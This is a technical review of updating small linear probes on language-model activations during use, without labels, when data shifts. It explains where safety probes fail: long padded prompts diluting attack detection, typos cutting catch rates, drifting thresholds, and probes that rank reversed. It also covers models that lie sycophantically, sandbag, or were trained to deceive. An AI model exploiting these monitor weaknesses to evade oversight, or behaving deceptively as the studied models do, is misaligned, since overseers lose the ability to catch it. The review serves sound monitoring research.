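# Updating small probes on language models during use, without labels, when the data shifts

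## Background: probes, distribution shift and training during use

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and outputs a score, without changing the model. Developers use probes to judge whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, whether a statement is false, or whether a model has already reached the right answer during a long stretch of reasoning. They usually train a probe once, on labelled data, and then freeze it. A frozen probe can fail when the prompts, the reasoning or the model later change.

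One response to distribution shift is to keep adjusting the probe during use. New labels are rarely available by then, so the adjustment has to rely on signals from the model or its inputs. Work that does this to probes is recent and scarce. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents its method, ORCA, as the first to bring training during use into the calibration of language-model reasoning. The general idea, test-time training, is older and comes from image recognition.

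### Hidden states, probes and thresholds

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of numbers at every layer. That vector is the hidden state, h. Its length d depends on the model: 5,120 for Qwen2.5-32B, 8,192 for Llama-3.3-70B. A linear probe computes

s = sigmoid(W·h + b)

where W holds one weight for each number in h, b is a single offset, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, W is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along it h lies.

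Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers. They trained a separate probe on the features of each layer of an image network and blocked the probes' gradients from reaching the network. Training a probe means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], over examples with labels y of 0 or 1. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

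A threshold τ turns the probe's score into a decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag cyber-offensive prompts to Google's Gemini models; a score above τ can trigger a safeguard. A common way to set τ is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate, such as 5%, run the probe on a sample of harmless prompts, and set τ to the score that 5% of them exceed.

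A probe can rank cases well and still misclassify many of them. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if every score falls by the same amount. For example, if harmless prompts score about 0.2, attacks score about 0.6, and the threshold τ is 0.5, the probe catches most attacks. If every score drops by 0.15 on a new source of prompts, attacks score about 0.45 and the probe misses almost all of them, although AUROC is the same.

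*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained probes on four small open models to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones. The training questions were in textbook prose, while the test questions were also written as patient messages, clinical notes and internet slang. The change of style lowered AUROC by 0.095 on average. The threshold was affected much more. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A threshold estimated from 200 statements is noisy, so part of that range may be due to chance.

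*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors that read a model's internals to catch jailbreaks (prompts built to get round its safeguards). Thresholds set for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless prompts exceeded that rate on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, because the curated prompts scored lower. A threshold can also fire less often than intended on new data. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a threshold set to fire 10% of the time on one body of text fired 3.8% of the time on number-heavy answers and 12.7% of the time on chat instructions.

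### Five kinds of shift

Training fits W, b and τ to one joint distribution of hidden states and labels, p(h, y). Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the one encountered during use. It is useful to distinguish five kinds of shift because they require different fixes.

In the most familiar kind of shift, new kinds of input change p(h), but the rule that assigns the labels stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories, up to about a million tokens. Their simplest probe, which averages W·h over all the tokens in a prompt, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. The likely cause is dilution, since a request of 1,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about a thousandth of the average. A redesigned probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3.03% of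 the long attacks, so a well-designed probe can sometimes handle a shift without any updating.

The share of positives, p(y), can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose a probe catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts. In a test set that is half attacks, about 95% of its flags are right. In traffic where one prompt in a thousand is an attack, fewer than 2% of its flags are right. The AUROC and the two error rates are the same in both cases, but the best threshold is different. Research datasets can easily hide this problem. Those of Mishra and colleagues, for example, are balanced by construction, with one correct and one wrong version of every fact.

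A change in the relation between hidden state and label, p(y | h), is harder to repair. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a dataset around a prompt that tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on this dataset and tested on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.28, which means it tended to rank them in reverse order, and changing the threshold can't fix that. A probe trained on all of their datasets together did well on every one, so the hidden states still contained the information needed to classify the statements.

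Developers also replace the model underneath the probe. The new model's hidden states differ from the old one's, often even in length, so the probe's weights may not fit. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes hidden states relative to a set of anchor tokens, which lets a probe move between models. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless content, a linear probe's recall at a 10% false-positive rate still fell from 82.0% on the model it was trained on to 55.4% on a different one.

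Further training of the same model can also affect how well probes work on new kinds of data. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of ordinary truth and tested them on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version. They fitted separate probes for each version, so the drop reflects a change in how the model encodes truth rather than the use of an outdated probe.

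Shift can also happen within a single answer. A long reasoning trace may begin by setting out the problem and end by checking a candidate solution, and the hidden states at these two stages may differ. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a distribution shift, alongside the shift between sets of prompts. The share of positives also changes along the trace. They label every step from the first correct attempt onward as positive, so positives are concentrated late in the trace.

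This makes it easy for a probe to learn position instead of correctness. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) found a similar shortcut when probing video-language models for whether the footage so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. When all the negative examples came from before the evidence appeared, elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950. When negatives came from both before and after, the AUROC fell to 0.527.

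### Test-time training

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights during use, by taking gradient steps on a loss that needs no outside label. Sun, Wang and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019; published at a conference in 2020). They started from the idea that even a single unlabelled image gives some information about the distribution it came from.

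One method of training during use starts with a network that has shared lower layers and two heads. One head classifies the object in the image, and the other predicts whether the program has rotated the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task that needs no human labels. Both heads are trained together during ordinary training. For each test image, the program updates the shared layers with ten gradient steps on the rotation loss before the object head makes its prediction. Other label-free losses, such as entropy minimisation, can replace the rotation loss.

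The gains were large on artificially corrupted images and small elsewhere. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of a standard test set, the error was 15.9%, compared with 16.7% for the same network without updates. Accuracy on video frames of airplanes did not improve. Many of those frames had black margins that revealed how the image had been rotated, and an image of a plane in open sky often doesn't show which way is up.

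Whether such an update helps comes down to the agreement of two gradients. A small step of size η on the self-supervised loss l_s changes the main loss l_m by approximately

−η ⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩

so the main loss falls when the inner product is positive. Sun and colleagues proved that a suitably small step is then certain to help, provided the main loss is smooth and convex. Their own networks do not satisfy that condition, but the relation held up there anyway: across 75 test sets, gradient agreement and improvement had a correlation of 0.93. The difficulty is that computing ∇l_m requires the true label. During use nobody can check the inner product, and every label-free update is a bet that it is positive.

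Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, moved the training into the architecture of a language model. A recurrent layer compresses everything it has read so far into a memory of fixed size, which that literature also calls a hidden state (a different thing from the vector h that a probe reads). Their layer makes this memory a small model with weights W_t and updates it by one rule as the text goes by:

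W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

Here x_t is the current token's vector, and the loss ℓ measures how well the small model reconstructs one learned view of x_t from another. In tests of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, predictions with these layers kept improving as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, while those of Mamba, a strong recurrent design of the time, stopped improving after 16,000.

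The design nests one training loop inside another. The inner loop updates W while the layer reads one sequence. Beforehand, the outer loop trains on many sequences to set everything else, including the views that define the inner loss. It has to differentiate through the inner updates, so it takes gradients of gradients. For a probe, the outer loop can choose the starting weights W₀ so that the scores are correct after the inner updates. It can use true labels because it finishes before deployment, while the inner loop has to run without them.

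*Agentic-TTT* (2026) describes two lines of work that followed in language models. One adapts a model to a single hard problem at a time, as in recent systems for open mathematical and scientific questions. The other uses quickly updated weights as memory for long contexts. In the second line, Feng, Luo and colleagues (*In-Place Test-Time Training*, 2026) update an existing matrix inside a standard language model chunk by chunk, which raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a long-context benchmark from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000 tokens. Khan, Ramji and colleagues (*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026) replace the gradient step with a second network, trained in advance, that takes the query as input and outputs a weight update directly.

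Any such method needs a rule for what happens to the updated weights when an input ends. Under a per-input reset, they return to their starting values before the next input. A bad update then affects only the input that caused it, and one user's text cannot affect another user's scores, but updates can use only evidence from the current input. ORCA works this way, and Feng and colleagues reset at document boundaries to keep information from leaking between documents.

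The alternative is to keep each update for later inputs. Sun and colleagues tried both approaches in their 2019 experiments. Keeping the updates usually gave better results on corrupted images, and on some kinds of corruption accuracy was still rising near the end of a stream of 50,000 images. However, they assumed that successive images come from the same distribution or a smoothly changing one. That assumption may not hold for a chat service whose users switch from tax law to Python to poetry, and a mistaken update would stay in the weights.

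### Why a probe is cheap to update

Zhou and colleagues' simplest probe has d + 1 weights, which is 5,121 for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with about 32 billion in the language model itself. At four bytes per weight, the probe takes up about 20 kilobytes, so a server could easily keep a separate copy for every conversation.

The arithmetic of an update is equally light. For a squared-error loss (s − C)², where C is the target, the gradient with respect to W is

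2(s − C) · s(1 − s) · h

Every term in this expression is known once the probe has produced its score and the method has supplied a target. The update adds a multiple of h to W. It needs no backward pass through the language model, because the model's weights are fixed and h is treated as a fixed input. By comparison, the image classifiers of 2019 needed ten backward passes through their shared layers for every image.

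Reading the probe also takes almost no extra compute, because the language model computes h anyway. Ben-Ami and colleagues measured 1.06 microseconds for the probe's dot product and 251 milliseconds for the model's forward pass. Updating a linear probe takes only a few more operations of the same size as the dot product. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier.

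The low price comes with a ceiling. If the hidden states no longer separate positives from negatives along any direction, no choice of W will recover the distinction. Within that limit, three things can change while the language model stays fixed:

- The weights, W and b. These allow the most freedom, because a new W can point the probe in a different direction altogether. They also need a training signal good enough to say which direction that should be.
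- The threshold, τ. Moving it changes which cases trigger an action and leaves the ranking alone, so it can correct an error rate but never an AUROC. It has the same effect on decisions as moving b.
- The scaling or alignment of the inputs. A method can re-centre and rescale each dimension of h using the mean and spread of recent unlabelled hidden states, or map a new model's hidden states into the coordinates of the old one. Rescaling amounts to a restricted change of W and b. It can alter the ranking, and it needs neither labels nor gradient steps.

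## How fixed probes fail on unfamiliar inputs

A fixed probe can be almost perfect on new examples of the kind it was trained on and worse than guessing on another kind, even though the language model is the same. These failures have different causes, and updating the probe without labels can fix only some of them.

### From one kind of truth to another

Ying and colleagues tested transfer on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also included expectation-inverted lies, where a true statement counts as the lie, and sycophantic lies. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who named an answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each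 lie with an honest example that had the same question and biography, but in which the user named the model's original answer.

Each linear probe was trained on one dataset, using layer-33 hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens, and tested on all the others. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five ordinary kinds of truth also worked well on each other's data. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. On older honesty benchmarks, such as concealed insider trading, results depended on which datasets were paired. Probes trained on ordinary truth were close to chance on the two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the other direction, the sycophancy probe had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional truth, and the expectation-inverted probe had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, meaning it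 tended to rank false answers above true ones.

One quantity predicts almost exactly which pairs transfer. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, and hidden states with covariance Σ in the test data, it is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs. The ordinary cosine between the weights, which ignores how the hidden states vary, explained 56%. So two probes can have very different weights and still behave alike, provided they differ only along directions in which the hidden states hardly move. Unfortunately the formula needs a probe trained on the new domain, and therefore labels from it, so it can't serve as a warning during use.

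A rule that stops a model's reasoning needs a probe that can tell right answers from wrong ones. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to do this. They kept the amount of training data constant while making it progressively less similar to the test data. They measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as a user discards those the probe rates least likely to be correct, scaled so that random discarding gives 0 and perfect discarding gives 1. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data. It scored 0.46 when a varied training mix left out only the test dataset, and 0.32 when all the training data came from one dataset for a different task.

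The model's own probability for its answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on the same questions. Only one probe-based method beat it on unfamiliar data, scoring 0.59 in one setting. For long answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less, but the model's own probability was no better than chance there either.

Scores on familiar data poorly predict how much a probe's score will drop on unfamiliar data. A last-layer probe scored 0.54 on familiar short answers, not far below the middle-layer probe. When Stacey and colleagues instead trained both probes on a single different question-answering dataset, the middle-layer probe scored 0.26 and the last-layer probe scored −0.12.

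### Longer prompts and typing errors

A probe can fail on longer prompts even when their subject stays the same. In Kramár and colleagues' tests of Gemini's production probes, whether a probe missed attacks or flagged harmless prompts depended on how it combined its per-token values. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better on long attacks than plain averaging. It missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. Probes that take a maximum over tokens tended to flag harmless prompts instead. One of them caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.12% of the short prompts they were built from. A maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, so a threshold set on short prompts is too low for long ones. The researchers report error rates at one threshold for all lengths, so their results don't show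 how well the probes still ranked long attacks above harmless long prompts.

Typing errors cause a subtler failure. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the last token of the user's message. They then added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, mostly near the end. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, even with the threshold reset for the misspelled prompts. Most attack scores barely moved, but a minority dropped sharply, which no single threshold can correct.

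A typo rotates the hidden state at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect falls below 15% of that within about ten tokens. David and colleagues appended a fixed 30-token suffix to the user's message and trained the probe to read there instead. This reduced the loss from typos from 12.0 percentage points to 0.6, whereas training the original probe on misspelled prompts left a loss of 3.7.

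### Reversed probes and perfect aliasing

An AUROC near zero means that a probe ranks examples almost perfectly in reverse. Jayabahu (2026) produced this result on purpose in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user introduces himself as an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Reinforcement learning produced a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied on every trial with a rival.

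The model is supposed to give the true bit on ally trials and the opposite bit on rival trials. Labels from ally trials alone therefore fit a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer equally well, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states. The hidden states still encoded the truth, but the first probe had learned something closer to the prescribed answer.

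The comparison is slightly uneven because the mixed probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have. The prompt also states the bit explicitly, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it. Aliasing does not always produce a reversal. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-only probes for those models had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

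In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen versions of the system prompt. For each version, he compared a frozen probe, trained once on a reference prompt, with a probe refitted on that version's ally trials. On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. In the worst case, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. The refitted probe had correct labels and fresh data from the right prompt, but its predictions on rival trials were still mostly reversed because it was refitted only on ally trials. An update without labels can fail in the same way, and it has less information to work with.

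Freezing a probe is also risky. On a version of the game where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, one frozen probe scored only 0.282, while probes refitted on that version scored 1.000.

### What an update could repair without labels

These failures look alike in a table of AUROCs but call for different repairs. The table sorts them by what has changed.

| Failure | What changes | Effect on ranking | Possible repair without labels |
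|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Every hidden state moves by the same vector | None | Re-centre the inputs or move the threshold |
| Change of scale | The hidden states spread out or shrink | None, if every dimension scales alike | Rescale the inputs or move the threshold |
| Rotated direction | The direction that separates the classes turns | AUROC falls | Relearn the direction, if the old probe is still mostly right |
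| Missing signal | The hidden states no longer separate the classes | AUROC nears 0.5 | None; the probe has to read another layer or token |
| Reversed relation | Positives and negatives swap places | AUROC falls below 0.5 | None |

Probe scores often shift or change scale on unfamiliar datasets. David and colleagues trained probes on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, repeating this for every dataset. Seven of the held-out datasets contained both attacks and harmless prompts. An attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.918 within these seven but fell to 0.810 when their scores were pooled, because a score that was high for one dataset was ordinary for another. All five probe designs flagged more than 97% of the conversations in one set of harmless tool-use conversations.

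Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found an equally stark case in Llama-3.3-70B. They tested a probe on a dataset in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests showed that it knows them. The probe's AUROC was 0.936, but with a threshold set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. The AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because just checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives 0.916.

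Even an offset is harder to correct than the table suggests, because a change in the share of positives can shift the mean score in the same way. Suppose positives average +2 before the sigmoid, negatives average −2, and half of the training cases are positive, so the overall mean is 0. If only a tenth of new cases are positive and nothing else has changed, the mean drops to −1.6. A rule that re-centres the scores would add 1.6 to all of them and cause false alarms.

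Adding background text to a prompt can be enough to cause rotation. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) took the difference between a model's hidden states for a true and a false answer about the same statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two difference vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers, but they never lined up. The passage usually also made the vector longer, which is a change of scale. On one set of geographical fact-checks, its squared length in the last layer grew by 8% to 18%, depending on the model.

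Without labels, a method has to infer a rotated direction from how the data is distributed, and the most prominent pattern may be the wrong one. When Ying and colleagues plotted their hidden states along the directions of greatest variance, true and false statements were mixed together. An update that followed those directions would probably track something other than truth, such as the topic.

A probe can fail because the signal it needs is missing from the layer it reads, though this is easier to recognise in hindsight. In the version of Jayabahu's game where the model has to infer the bit, probes on Gemma-2-9B were at chance up to layer 16 and perfect by layer 24. Updating a layer-16 probe could not have helped, because the bit wasn't yet linearly readable at that layer. Replacing the language model can cause several of these failures at once.

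### Four hidden states with two sets of labels

No label-free method can reliably correct for a reversed relation between hidden states and labels. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and two new datasets contain the same four hidden states with opposite labels. A label-free method receives the same inputs from both datasets, so it has no way to distinguish them.

| Hidden state | Label in dataset A | Label in dataset B |
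|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 1 | 0 |
| +2 | 1 | 0 |

A label-free rule takes the hidden states and the starting probe as input. Both are the same for datasets A and B, so the rule produces the same scores for both. Because the labels in B are the reverse of those in A, scores with an AUROC of a on A have an AUROC of 1 − a on B, and the average is 0.5 for any such rule.

A probe with W = 1 and b = 0 gives scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, which is the right order for A and the wrong order for B. If the probe then trains on its own guesses, treating every score above 0.5 as a positive label, W increases, say to 3, and the scores move towards 0 and 1. The cross-entropy loss falls from 0.22 to 0.03 on A and rises from 1.72 to 4.53 on B. Someone without labels sees the same apparent improvement on both datasets, because the probe has become more confident on each.

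A single correct label on any of the four points would resolve the ambiguity, as would assuming that the starting probe is right more often than wrong. A label-free method has to make some assumption of this kind.

The example is less artificial than it looks. On the rival trials in Jayabahu's game, "the true bit" and "the prescribed answer" are opposite labels for identical hidden states, so a probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to one. The same is true of the expectation-inverted statements. A developer who wants to catch falsehoods and one who wants to catch answers the user didn't ask for need opposite outputs from the same hidden states, and no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine which output is wanted.

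In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) consider language models in general. They divide a shift into an observable and an unobservable part, and argue that established corrections address only the observable part. Their own method bounds worst-case performance instead of trying to correct for the unobservable part.

However, hidden states can differ even when the text is identical. Al Zami and colleagues collected 78 lies and 112 honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, all with the same wording: "I do not know the answer." They built a direction by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. It separated the lies from the honest answers with an AUROC of 0.793, while the best 2.5% of random directions scored 0.733 or more. The lies and honest answers respond to different questions, so some of that separation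 may reflect the questions rather than what the model knows. On a small comparable set from Gemma-3-27B, with 34 lies, the method did no better than random directions.

### Fixing transfer before deployment

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by restricting what a probe can learn. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had two small Llama models play eight deceptive roles, such as a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the hidden states for each role and found the main directions along which the roles differ. A probe received only three numbers per example, its positions along the first three of these directions, so it could learn little that was specific to one dataset. Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, especially where ordinary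 probes had done badly, but some results within a single dataset got worse.

The method failed on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, where Al Zami and colleagues measured an average transfer AUROC of 0.639 for probes on persona coordinates and 0.732 for ordinary probes. A single direction built from a larger set of roles scored 0.916 without any training on lies. On Qwen2.5-72B, however, a direction built the same way scored 0.453, below the ordinary probe's 0.559.

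Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played lies in Llama-3.1-8B. It had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Probes trained on those two targets, using only the 100 main directions of the role-play data, reached 0.936 and 0.869. Those 100 directions therefore contained the signal for both targets, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction.

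A probe trained on role-play reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging using about 15 of the 100 directions, chosen with labelled target examples. Yoo and Skapars then tried choosing directions without target data, by having a language model read the examples at both ends of each direction and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other settings. Probes on the 19 directions it rated highest scored 0.881 on insider trading, closing most of the gap, and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing a quarter of it.

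The simpler remedy is to train on more kinds of data. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains, and it roughly matched the best specialised probe in each, but its training data included labelled examples from every domain. Testing on a dataset left out of training is harder. Al Zami and colleagues' probes averaged 0.732 on the other datasets when trained on one, and 0.850 on the held-out dataset when trained on all the rest. David and colleagues trained probes on 28 datasets. These averaged between 0.81 and 0.92 on the held-out dataset, depending on the design, compared with 0.998 for a linear probe on familiar data.

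Some fixed probes still work on unfamiliar inputs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes trained on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where significant harm is possible. It reports that they performed robustly on varied real-world data, and a conference abstract of the same work gives a mean AUROC above 0.91. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a frozen probe detects when a model has attached information in its prompt to the wrong entity. Its average advantage over the model's own confidence was 0.100 under unseen vocabulary, unseen filler text and more competing information, and the advantage was positive for all six models under each change.

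Researchers disagree about whether to aim for one broad probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of system prompt used in training explained about 71% of the variation in how well deception probes performed. They recommend specialised probes because different prompts worked best for different kinds of deception. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues shows that specialisation isn't always necessary when labelled examples of every kind are available. Neither result gives much reason to expect a probe to detect a kind of deception that nobody has labelled.

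A developer who can foresee a shift and get labels for it has good reason to train on it. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.34% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts. Adapting the probe later avoids the need to predict the shift, but it can fix only errors that are detectable from the unlabelled hidden states. Broad training also helps later adaptation, because it makes the probe more likely to start out mostly right on unfamiliar data. A label-free update may make a probe worse if it isn't mostly right to begin with.

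## Label-free signals a probe can learn from

A gradient step on the cross-entropy loss adds

η(t − p)h

to a linear probe's weights, where η is the step size, t is the target (the true label in ordinary training) and p = sigmoid(z) is the probe's score for the logit z = W·h + b. The cheapest substitute for a true label is the probe's own score, which brings no new evidence. The language model can provide more, for example by finishing its reasoning or rating its own confidence, but this takes extra computation and may come too late for the input at hand.

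### The probe's own guesses

In self-training, the target is a hard pseudo-label, which is 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The least certain guesses have the most influence on the weights. For example, a case with a score of 0.73 adds 0.27ηh to the weights, while one with a score of 0.99 adds only 0.01ηh.

Self-training assumes that most pseudo-labels, the classifier's own guesses, are correct. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives a reason to expect this for a linear classifier after a small shift. If most cases are far from the decision boundary and the data move only a short distance, only the few cases near the boundary can end up on the wrong side, so most pseudo-labels remain correct. The argument doesn't cover a sudden jump to a different kind of input.

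*Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) updates a classifier on pseudo-labels, which are the classifier's own guesses, as unlabelled data arrive. When the guesses are wrong, the classifier can repeatedly overfit to its own mistakes, which the paper calls confirmation bias. The paper uses an ensemble to identify unreliable guesses, while other methods keep only guesses above a confidence threshold.

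Even without a shift, self-training can get the offset b wrong if one class is more common, according to the theory in *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022). It still finds the best direction for W as long as the starting classifier is at least somewhat informative. Keeping only confident guesses reduces the error but does not fix the offset. A probe for rare attacks could therefore still rank inputs well while its scores drift away from the threshold.

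The studies that support updating on pseudo-labels during use all tested ordinary classifiers, and none tried it on a language model probe.

### Entropy minimisation

Entropy measures how undecided a score is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

It is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Its derivative with respect to the logit is −z·p(1 − p), so a step that lowers the entropy adds

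η·z·p(1 − p)·h

to the weights. At z = 1, p is 0.731 and the factor z·p(1 − p) is about 0.197. At z = −1 the factor is −0.197. The step always has the same sign as the logit, so it pushes the score further in the direction it already leans.

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, with one positive case at +1 and one negative case at −1, and let b = 0. A probe with W = 1 ranks the two cases correctly, and a probe with W = −1 ranks them in reverse. The table shows how entropy steps change each probe when η = 1 and the gradient is averaged over the two cases.

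| | Correct probe: start | After 1 step | After 10 steps | Reversed probe: start | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight W | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.96 | −1.00 | −1.20 | −2.96 |
| Score of the positive case | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Cross-entropy with the true labels | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 3.01 |
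| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier example with pseudo-labels, the loss falls equally for both probes and gives no warning about the second.

Training on hard pseudo-labels moves the probe in the same direction as minimizing entropy, but the step sizes differ. Pseudo-label steps are largest near z = 0, where the probe gives both classes nearly equal probability. Entropy steps shrink to zero there, peak at about |z| = 1.5 and then shrink again. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, proved that the two methods make identical updates if the loss is exp(−|z|), a common substitute for entropy, and the pseudo-labels are refreshed after every step.

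With many inputs, entropy steps can also change the features' relative weights, as well as stretching the scores. Chen and colleagues analysed a linear classifier that relies partly on a spurious feature, which was correlated with the label in training but is unrelated to it in the new data. For cases far from the boundary, random variation in that feature raises the average loss, so the updates shrink its weight. For cases near the boundary, the same variation lowers the loss by moving scores away from zero, so the weight grows. Overall, the weight shrinks if the classifier starts out reasonably accurate and the classes are well separated and not broken into isolated clumps.

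Their experiments with small neural networks agreed with the theory. A network that had learned to judge gender partly by hair colour improved from 81% to 88% accuracy, although in that experiment they also kept training on the old labelled data. For digits whose colour matched their class 95% of the time in training, accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. When the match in training was 97%, the network relied more on colour, and the updates lowered its accuracy from 72% to 67%.

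The method is best known from image recognition, where *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) updated classifiers on batches of unlabelled test images. It re-estimated the mean and spread used in each normalisation layer, then took entropy steps on the layers' scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error was 40.8% without updates, 17.3% with re-estimation alone, 15.7% with pseudo-labels and 14.3% with entropy steps. Most of the gain therefore came from re-estimation, which rescales the inputs to each layer. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, the updates raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

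Resetting the probe for each input removes the variety of inputs that makes entropy useful. An entropy step on a single hidden state h adds to that state's logit a positive multiple of its current value, so the logit can't change sign. Wang and colleagues point out that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by putting all the probability on the most likely class, so they use batches. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) reports that Tent with one image per step did worse than the unadapted classifier.

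For another hidden state h′ in the same reasoning trace, the step changes the logit by

η·z·p(1 − p)·(h·h′ + 1)

where the 1 comes from updating b. If the hidden states at different steps point in similar directions, an early score below 0.5 pulls the later scores down too. A probe that correctly judges the first steps to be unfinished could then miss the point where the answer becomes right. ORCA avoids using the probe's own guess as a target, and instead trains towards a constant zero.

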